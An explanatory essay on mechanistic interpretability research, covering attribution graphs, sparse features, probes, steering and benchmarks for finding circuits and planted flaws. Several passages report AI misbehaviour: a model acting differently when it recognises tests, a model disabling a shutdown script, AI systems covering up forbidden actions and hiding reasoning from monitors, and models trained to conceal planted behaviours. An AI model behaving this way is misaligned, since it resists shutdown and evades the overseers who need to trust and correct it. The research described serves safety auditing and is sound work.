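*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For one prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

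The team tested this account on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital". The team then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, and the team found this step without first dividing up the weights.

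### Few features or separate mechanisms?

Once transcoder features replace the neurons, mechanism separability follows almost automatically in that part of the substitute model. Only a few hundred of 30 million features are active at any token, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing because it contributes nothing. The original model shares this separability only if it responds to changes in the same way as the substitute.

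Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing features in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. So the graphs are a useful guide to what depends on what, but they don't show that the original model has the same parts. Transcoders' poor results on altered activations in the comparison with VPD support the same conclusion.

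Some behaviours do look separable in the original model. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, features for the final digits 6 and 9 determine that the sum ends in 5, while other features estimate it at around 92. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the first path but left the second mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Lindsey and colleagues call this a particularly clear case of modular mechanisms. They found several parallel paths on almost every prompt, but the paths only sometimes handled distinct parts of the task and worked fairly independently.

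*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which subgraph of a model's own parts, at a given size, best reproduces the model's full output. In a variety of language models, a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, could reconstruct the most probable next tokens. That fits the idea that a model needs few parts on any one input. However, such a subgraph may still miss the probabilities the model gives to less likely tokens.

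To understand an output, a reader may need to know about features that are inactive on the current input. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model invents an answer about someone whose name it merely recognises, the explanation has to include why the "can't answer" features were off. A graph of active features omits them, and finding them among tens of millions of inactive features is hard without a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues found this circuit by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

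### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that the published cases are successes and that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained reader usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, so one person might explain about a thousand prompts in a working year.

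Error nodes can hide the most important part of a computation. In one test, a model refused a request for password-stealing software that had been disguised with scrambled capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal to what triggered it. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This failure is a practical problem because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

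Frozen attention causes a different problem. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributed the answer to a feature that responds to text after "(B)". This doesn't explain how the model determined that B was right, because that step happens through attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

Multiple-choice questions had already proved hard to analyze in a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer. They worked with whole attention heads and layers of neurons because transcoders did not exist yet. Their tools for locating important parts scaled without difficulty and identified a small set, including heads that promote the correct letter.

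Explaining those heads was harder. They seemed to track an option's place in the list, such as "second item", but this only partly explained their behavior when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. So in 2023, researchers could already find the relevant parts of a large model but couldn't say what those parts computed.

Anthropic's researchers have since begun to explain attention patterns too. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains them through pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, and adds the results to attribution graphs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of active features per token. With 235 active features at each token, a single head has 235 × 235 = 55,225 pairs for every two tokens, although many may be negligible.

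Studying attention heads one by one can also mislead, because several may perform a function together. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) still describe the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They look for a few interpretable directions along which the attending token and the attended token have to match.

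### Features that keep splitting

It is also unclear which features are the right ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature stops activating in some cases that more specific features cover, so it comes to represent something like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

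Feature splitting makes it harder to apply an explanation of one prompt to another, because the same mechanism may appear under different features. A smaller transcoder has broader features but captures less of the model. Grouping features by hand helps with one graph at a time, but it takes labour and probably loses some information. Some researchers are instead developing autoencoders with features at several levels of generality. Goodfire argues that parameter decomposition should avoid splitting altogether, because its components have to withstand ablation in any combination.

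Feature labels are also unreliable. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found, for example, that a feature they had labeled "the sum ends in 5" responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. No such complete check exists for a feature that seems to concern harmful requests.

### From one prompt to the whole model

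An attribution graph describes the model's computation on one prompt and may not hold on others. A general explanation needs connections between features that hold on every prompt. Researchers can calculate these connections, called global weights, by comparing one feature's output direction with another's input direction, but superposition makes some of the weights spurious.

Suppose a network only has to copy three features through two neurons, and it represents them as directions 120 degrees apart. The global weight from each feature to its own copy is 1. Because the directions are not orthogonal, each feature also has a weight of −0.5 to each of the other two copies, which adds six unwanted connections in total. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. A reader could ignore them here because they are smaller than the useful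 weights. In more realistic toy models, and apparently in real networks, useful weights and interference weights overlap in size.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a trained one-layer transformer. In one example, the model is completing "ACETYLCHOLINE" and the last token it has seen is "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other contributions outweigh it, and the model predicts "E". Someone who interpreted the model by its largest weights would therefore pick out a connection that only makes its predictions worse.

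Spelling out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million weights, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. This longer description may be easier to read than the original, as long as each behaviour uses only a small part of it.

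Filtering is harder in larger models. Haiku's 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, too many to ablate one by one. Ameisen and colleagues instead multiply each weight by how strongly its two features tend to be active together, which takes less compute. This removes connections between features that are never active together, and many of the remaining connections make sense. But a feature that reliably suppresses another is also never active at the same time as it, so the measure can miss connections like the one that keeps the "can't answer" feature off.

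Restricting the analysis to one subject works better. In the 18-layer model, the team mapped the connections among 2,931 features involved in adding two-digit numbers, and most of them were interpretable. This gives a general account of one behaviour, and researchers might build accounts of others in the same way. They would still have to find out whether the accounts hold when several behaviours are active together, which VPD's ablation tests are meant to check.

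Attribution graphs largely avoid interference, because two features that are never active together never appear in the same graph. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason for studying graphs. They think people can probably ignore interference weights when studying alignment, though they are not fully convinced. One hypothesis is that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Anybody who wants to guarantee a model's behaviour would have to account for interference weights, just as Gross and colleagues had to account for noise in their proofs.

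### Are the features useful?

An incomplete list of features could still be useful, but some of the most direct tests of this have been disappointing. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of attack absent from the training examples. A simple linear probe, which learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples, did nearly perfectly. Classifiers built from a few sparse autoencoder features fitted the training examples but did clearly worse on the new attacks. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

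As a result, the team deprioritized sparse autoencoders some months before announcing its broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that one reason for results like these is that the features often do not include the concept a task needs.

Defenders reply that this was the wrong kind of task for sparse autoencoders. The researchers already knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it, which suits a probe. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that sparse autoencoders are better for finding things nobody has thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues make a similar case for attribution graphs, because they expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it.

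Features can reveal behavior that researchers didn't suspect. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", researchers asked Haiku to continue a poem whose first line ends in "grab it". They expected it to improvise until it needed a rhyme, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A probe could have tested for this planning, but only if somebody had already suspected it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan the others or the transcoder missed the relevant features.

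The reply seems right about exploration, since a tool that often misses what it is used to look for can still turn up surprises. But it concedes a good deal, because failing to find a problem with such a tool is weak evidence that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues say much the same about safety audits.

Researchers continue to use and adapt these tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for popular open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour. In the same series, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe autoencoders that average over a whole turn of a conversation.

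However, the team that took complete decomposition furthest no longer treats it as the main aim. One reason Lindsey gives is a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Some of Anthropic's newer work doesn't use a list of features. For example, the company has trained Claude to translate its own activations into ordinary text.

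## Can a model be studied without taking it apart?

Some critics think that complete decomposition was never a sensible aim. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that large networks are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and weak, nonlinear connections between them. Scientists usually study such systems by looking for higher-level regularities. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by measuring each neuron's contribution. On this view, researchers can accept that a network's computation is entangled and look for patterns across many neurons, without first working out which parts produce them.

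Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the size of the models. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind, about a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built something far simpler. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and they expect it to leave out the unusual cases, where many of the risks are. They also describe the returns from more than a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent".

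### How well does the analogy hold?

The comparison with weather has the same weakness as Simon's building analogy. The details of a network may not average out the way molecular motions do, as the six "an" neurons in Llama show.

Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that biologists don't start from subatomic particles. But biologists do take organisms apart, and they traced sickle-cell disease to a change in a single amino acid of one protein. Interpretability researchers don't always start from the lowest level either, since features and circuits are higher-level than individual weights. Biology is therefore a reason to look for the right level of description, which may well be one that divides the model into parts.

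Psychology is the closest match and the least encouraging. Psychologists know a lot about how people behave on average but often can't predict what a given person will do, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about that particular model. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that people can't fully explain even their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over another. But that is a limit on introspection, and researchers can instead record every activation in a network, which nobody can do with a human brain.

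Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, puts more weight on this difference. He replies to sceptics that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things. He is right that networks are easier to experiment on, because researchers can run the same input a thousand times and change one activation each time. But people designed only the architecture and the training procedure, and training set the weights. The explanation of how a network works may also be long, even if the experiments are easy.

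The argument from size is weaker against an explanation of a single behaviour, such as closing quotation marks. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, but it applies equally to higher-level methods. Researchers who average over many examples of deception to find a pattern that represents it may miss an unusual kind.

The track record is mixed evidence too. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. The maps barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. The list also includes a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of texts. Both cases show that people accepted explanations too easily, but saliency maps never described a network's computation, so their failure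 reveals little about reverse engineering. The account of modular addition has survived much harder tests, at least for the frequencies. But the critics are mostly right that nobody has achieved anything comparable on large models.

They also point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, and infer that the organisation between components matters more than the components themselves. The remaining components may instead be compensating for the missing layers, as happened when researchers removed one of the six "an" neurons.

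### Reading a concept

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop, which looks for patterns of activity that stand for concepts and then changes them. A common tool for finding such patterns is the linear probe. Researchers collect activations x from texts that they have labelled, for example as harmful or harmless, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

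score = w · x + b

is positive for harmful texts and negative for harmless ones. If harmful requests give activations near (2, 1) and harmless ones near (0, 1), then w = (1, 0) and b = −1 give scores of about 1 and −1. Nobody has to know how the network produced these activations. Smith and colleagues' nearly perfect detector of harmful intent was a probe of this kind.

A linear probe can read a concept only if the concept has a direction. Suppose exactly one of two neurons is on when a request is harmful, and both or neither are on when it is harmless. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b gives the two harmful patterns scores of w₁ + b and w₂ + b, and the two harmless patterns scores of b and w₁ + w₂ + b. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, so the harmful scores can't both be positive while the harmless scores are both negative. No linear probe can read this concept from these two neurons,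 even though together they determine whether the request is harmful.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads concepts from a model's activations without labelled examples. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. Averaging these tables over many positions in text gives one table per layer, which translates activations into words. Some positions produce very noisy tables, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) sorted the activations into clusters, fitted a table to each, and combined the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the worst clusters. This version better revealed the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning. It still applies the same table to every text, so it relies on directions keeping roughly the same meaning across texts.

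### Changing a concept

Steering uses a direction to change what a model does. The simplest version needs two prompts, one with a concept and one without it. Suppose a layer has activations (3, 1) on "you are in a test" and (1, 1) on "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting the second from the first gives the steering vector, v = (2, 0). If the layer later has activations (2.5, 4) and researchers subtract v, the model continues from (0.5, 4), as if the prompt had contained much weaker signs of a test.

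*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic used this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Their best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

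The result shows that the original 0% was misleading, but 8% may not be the model's true rate. Steering only partly removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, and it can have side effects that look like a change of behaviour. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test without making blackmail more likely, while others did make it more likely. Unless we know how the model uses its suspicion, it is hard to tell which of these vectors removed it and which only stopped the model from expressing it.

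Steering also depends on how separate the concepts are. If the direction for "this is a test" is at 60 degrees to the direction for "this text is formal", removing 2 units of the first lowers the reading of the second by 2 × cos 60° = 1. Later layers also have to respond to the change. Goel and colleagues found a link between a feature's later connections and the success of steering, which suggests that steering relies on some structure even when the person using it ignores that structure.

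Sometimes researchers find the right steering direction by studying the mechanism. In November 2025, Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to harm-detection features at one position in the text, which combine with refusal features at another and reduce the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Steering worked here, but it relied on the kind of mechanistic analysis that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to scale down.

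### Putting activations into words

Probes and steering vectors handle one concept at a time, usually one chosen in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train language models to describe activations in ordinary text. One copy of the model under study writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for making the rebuilt activation close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

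During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed its case studies with other methods. It also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

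The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle start using certain phrases as a code that only they understand, though the descriptions did become more informative to outside readers during training. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the describing model can invent thoughts that the other model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given phrase. The descriptions also cover only what an activation contains, not how the model computed it or what the model will do with it.

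### The pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now recommends starting with simple methods like these. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains that the team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal because progress, both its own and other groups', had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left large, persistent errors. Ablation results were hard to interpret because other parts of the network compensated for the ablated part. Models had also begun to write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so an explanation of one behaviour might have to cover many runs of the network. Inherently interpretable models looked too expensive to build at the frontier.

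The team now chooses a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. It then looks for a "proxy task", a problem in current models that it can use to measure progress towards this goal. For example, one group of researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether a second group can discover it. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only if those fail. It still welcomes exploration, but aims to see within about two weeks whether the work is productive.

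One simple method is to read what the model writes. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while working through maths problems that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended their investigation there, without examining the model's activations.

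Critics worry about what this approach will miss. In the comments on the post, one reader argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, let alone within ten years, and that planning for impact steers people away from such discoveries. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* predicts that measurable results will crowd out understanding, because a project survives by beating a baseline whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The hidden-goal game partly answers this concern, since its score depends on understanding something about the model. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability, a field still small enough that a change of fashion matters a lot.

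Anthropic's team made a similar choice. According to Lindsey's update of December 2026, it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new work on describing how models think at different levels of abstraction. Part of the reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In addition, Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

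These are good reasons to work on something more urgent than full decomposition, but they don't imply that large models can't be decomposed. DeepMind's reasons come closer to implying this, although the team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. The success of simple methods doesn't show that computation is entangled either, since a steering vector could work equally well in a network with perfectly separate mechanisms.

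### Several levels at once

Neuroscientists have faced the same choice for decades, and many reject it. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels of analysis. Their example is a cash register:

| Level | What it covers | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | what the system does | it adds prices |
| Algorithmic | which steps and representations it uses | it adds decimal digits from the right and carries |
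| Implementation | which physical parts carry out the steps | gears or electronic circuits |

Like Hendrycks and Hiscott, they think research should start from behaviour, because some regularities aren't visible in the parts. Nobody studying a single bird would find that birds in a flock steer towards the average heading of their neighbours. They also mention that mapping every neuron and connection in a tiny worm was not enough to explain how it behaves. But they still see a need to study the lowest level, because each level contributes something the others can't, and findings at one level limit what is possible at the others.

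Researchers could distinguish the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition only by examining how the neurons produced the scores.

He, Achterberg and colleagues apply the levels to deception. At the top level, researchers have to define what counts as lying for an AI system and when lying is advantageous. At the middle level, they ask how the model represents the truth alongside an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the bottom level, they ask whether particular layers or attention heads do this or the computation is spread throughout the model. Most interpretability research has been at the bottom level, and the top level remains the least explored.

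At its middle level, this framework requires steps that a person can tell apart. It doesn't require modules of neurons, because the steps of an algorithm can be distinct even if the same neurons carry out all of them. If a computation were fully entangled, researchers might still be able to describe what the model does and list its weights, but have little to say about the algorithm it uses.

### How far this goes for each aim

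A direction is often enough for editing a model. Someone can weaken a single concept without modules, provided that the concept's direction doesn't overlap much with others that matter. This is a weaker requirement than mechanism separability, because the computation that produces the concept can be arbitrarily tangled.

Prediction is harder. Higher-level regularities work well on inputs similar to those researchers have studied, and the harmful-intent probe also worked on some new kinds of attack. But researchers can't tell from a probe when it will stop working. On a new kind of input, the model might represent harm along a different direction, and the probe's score would stay low. Sonnet 4.5's test results show the same danger in predicting behaviour, because the tests differed from real use in a way that affected how the model behaved.

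Methods that don't start from a chosen concept are more useful for finding unknown flaws. Nanda still values sparse autoencoders for this reason in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he discussed aiming to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other safety methods to fill the gaps. If these figures held and errors were independent, a monitor would have an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of catching a given concept on a single occasion. Over many occasions, the chance would approach 90% but go no higher, because the monitor would never detect a tenth of the concepts, and a flaw involving one of them could go unnoticed indefinitely.

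None of these methods can give a guarantee, and their supporters mostly don't claim they can. Nanda now thinks that completely reverse engineering a model to be certain it contains no deception is too narrow a goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott propose setting safety objectives and checking directly whether a model's representations meet them, but such checks cover only the inputs tested. A proof like those of Gross and colleagues would have to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, which is nearly the whole model when the explanation is a single direction.

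## Which experiments would show whether modularity is needed?

An experiment could compare how the work needed to explain a model faithfully grows with model size, in ordinary models and in modular ones that perform equally well. If people can explain a large model only by dividing it into modules, the work should grow much faster for ordinary models. If modules are merely convenient, it should grow at about the same rate for both, or ordinary models should be just as easy to explain. No published study seems to have measured both rates, though several have measured something similar.

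### Pairs of models with equal loss

A direct test would use pairs of language models at several sizes. Researchers would train one model in each pair normally and the other to be modular or sparse, until both reached the same loss. Separate teams would then explain the models without being told which kind they had. Perfect blinding is hard because anyone who inspects a sparse model will notice that almost all its weights are zero. But the people who score the explanations can work blind, and the teams don't need to know what the experiment is about.

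Each team's score should depend on what it can do with its explanation. The team would predict the model's behaviour on new inputs chosen by someone else, including strange ones. It would also have to change one behaviour without disturbing others, and say whether the model contains a planted flaw. Some models should have no planted flaw, so that teams lose points for false alarms.

The cost is the number of hours a team needs to reach a fixed standard on all of this. The figures below are invented:

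| Size of ordinary model | Modular partner | Ordinary model, if modules are needed | Ordinary model, if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million weights | 100 hours | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 180,000 | 20,000 |

At the smallest size, both hypotheses predict that the ordinary model takes twice as long to explain as its modular partner, so telling them apart requires measuring how explanation time grows across several sizes. If the time is proportional to Nᵇ, where N is the size of the ordinary model, then b is 1 when a tenfold increase in size multiplies the time by ten, and about 1.48 when it multiplies the time by thirty. At a trillion weights, the modular partner would take 10 million hours to explain, or about 5,000 working years. The ordinary model would take 10,000 working years if modules are not needed and about 2.4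 million if they are.

Measuring this would take many teams. In the example, the ratio between the two costs rises ninefold, from 2 to 18, and calculating that rise requires four measured costs. If each measurement is typically off by a factor of two, the calculated rise is typically off by a factor of four, so a ninefold rise could easily be chance. Using four pairs at each size would reduce the typical error to a factor of two and make the same result fairly convincing.

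Gao and colleagues have come closest to this design. They found that circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one of similar loss. But that figure compares one pair of models, so it gives no growth rate, and they call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

### Does interpretability change with scale?

Researchers have compared more models in vision than in language. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine image models with 6.8 to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and some on 400 million. They picked about 84 units (neurons or similar) from each model and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new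 images would activate it more.

When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. The task was as easy as the researchers could make it, because the new images were the ones in the collection that activated the unit most and least. When they used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply.

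If units don't become easier to interpret as models grow, the work of labelling them all rises at least in proportion to their number. But the two hypotheses differ over the interactions between units, not over labelling, and this study didn't test those interactions.

The method also had a flaw. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit did *not* respond to. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses their order, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23.

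In a study of six models, Colin and colleagues asked people to click where a feature would respond in a new image, or to describe the feature in words. An older model scored 86 on the clicking task, and four newer ones of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Interpretability correlated negatively with accuracy at classifying and segmenting images, from −0.48 to −0.77, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. The paper concludes that interpretability is unrelated to ability, but six models are too few to show this. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which used automatic measures, found instead that smaller and less accurate models of one common type were often less interpretable.

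People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which came last of the six models on the clicking task. A team's sense that it understands a model is therefore a poor way to score future experiments.

The best precedent for a blind comparison in language models is *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues changed the neurons' activation function. Raters who didn't know which model a neuron came from looked for a clear hypothesis about what activated it. They quickly found one for 60% of neurons in the altered models and 35% in ordinary ones, at about the same loss. The gain was smaller in the largest models, which is the kind of trend the matched experiment would be designed to detect. The study apparently had only three raters, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the paper. AI raters might make larger studies affordable.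 In a blinded pilot in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models all gave the same visualisation method the highest scores.

Some of the altered models' complexity may also have been hidden from the raters. The new function leaves activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, which discourages features that spread over many neurons. On its own, the function made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a rescaling step restored their performance. Elhage and colleagues think this worked partly because spread-out features could survive as small activations, which the step then enlarged. The raters looked only at the activations before that step.

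### Benchmarks for finding circuits

People can't explain a circuit until they find it, and there are now standard tests of how well methods do this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, score a circuit C by

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how much higher the model scores the right answer than a particular wrong one, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 5 in the full model, 1 with everything ablated and 4 in the circuit, f is 3/4. They calculate f for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and report its average distance from 1, so lower is better.

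On sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", one of the best circuit-finding methods scored 0.03 for GPT-2, 0.02 and 0.04 for two mid-sized models, and 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B. Lower is better, and random circuits scored about 0.7. So finding this circuit got no harder as models grew about seventyfold, from 117 million to 8 billion parameters. Since these are all ordinary models, the result mildly supports the view that modularity isn't necessary. But the benchmark measures a circuit as a share of the model, and 1% of Llama's connections is far more to read than 1% of GPT-2's. Scores were also worse on harder tasks. Llama's best score on a set of difficult school science questions was 0.18.

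*MIB* also tests whether researchers can find and change a single step in a computation. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a direction in the activations represents the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The best method produced the expected answer 65% of the time in Llama and 44% in Gemma-2-2B. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The matched experiment could test edits in much the same way, by requiring researchers to predict what each change will do.

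A serious problem with circuit scores is that they can rank a worse circuit above a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to test whether a standard faithfulness score ranks the one that better reproduces the model's answers on new prompts higher. Among circuits found by four common methods, the score ranked the worse one higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

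Geng and colleagues trace this partly to ablation itself, which changes the signals that reach the circuit, so a circuit can score well because it suits the artificial signals. On a task that requires giving an end year later than the start year, setting the ablated signals to zero raised the rate of wrong preferences among edited versions of a known circuit from 4.4% to 53.4%. The preferred circuits there gave a later year about 26 percentage points less often than the circuits they beat. Geng and colleagues also replace signals when they test the circuits' answers, so their standard doesn't show the mechanism directly either. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, responds to this kind of problem by scoring circuits on six separate criteria.

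### Auditing models with planted flaws

Contests to find hidden flaws are closer to what people want from interpretability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model using one of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

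With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful tools used a second AI system to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model, and the best of them raised the success rate to 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model.

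A team in the matched experiment could therefore find a flaw without understanding anything about the model's internals. To measure how much an explanation helps, the experiment should give some teams only the model's outputs and credit the other teams only for what they achieve beyond that. The scoring should also penalize wrong guesses instead of allowing ten free attempts.

How researchers plant the flaw also affects how much the tools help. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. Such tools gave much smaller gains when the training used example conversations, and almost none when those models had also undergone the stronger training against confessing. In all 56 models, the flaw was a small addition to existing weights, which may be easier to isolate than one that develops during ordinary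 training. Both models in a pair would need the same flaw, planted in the same way and equally strong.

### Measuring the length of an explanation

Hours of work depend on how skilled a team is, so a measure that depends only on the explanation would help. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose that good explanations are compositional, faithful and concise. An explanation is compositional if someone can describe each part separately and work out the whole from the parts and their connections. It is faithful if each description is detailed enough to reconstruct what that part computes, up to a chosen error. Concise explanations have a short description length, which has three components:

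length = wiring + parts + interpretation

The first term, wiring, is the information needed to state how the parts connect, and the second is the information needed to state what each part computes. The third is the information needed to relate those computations to human concepts, and this amount depends on the reader.

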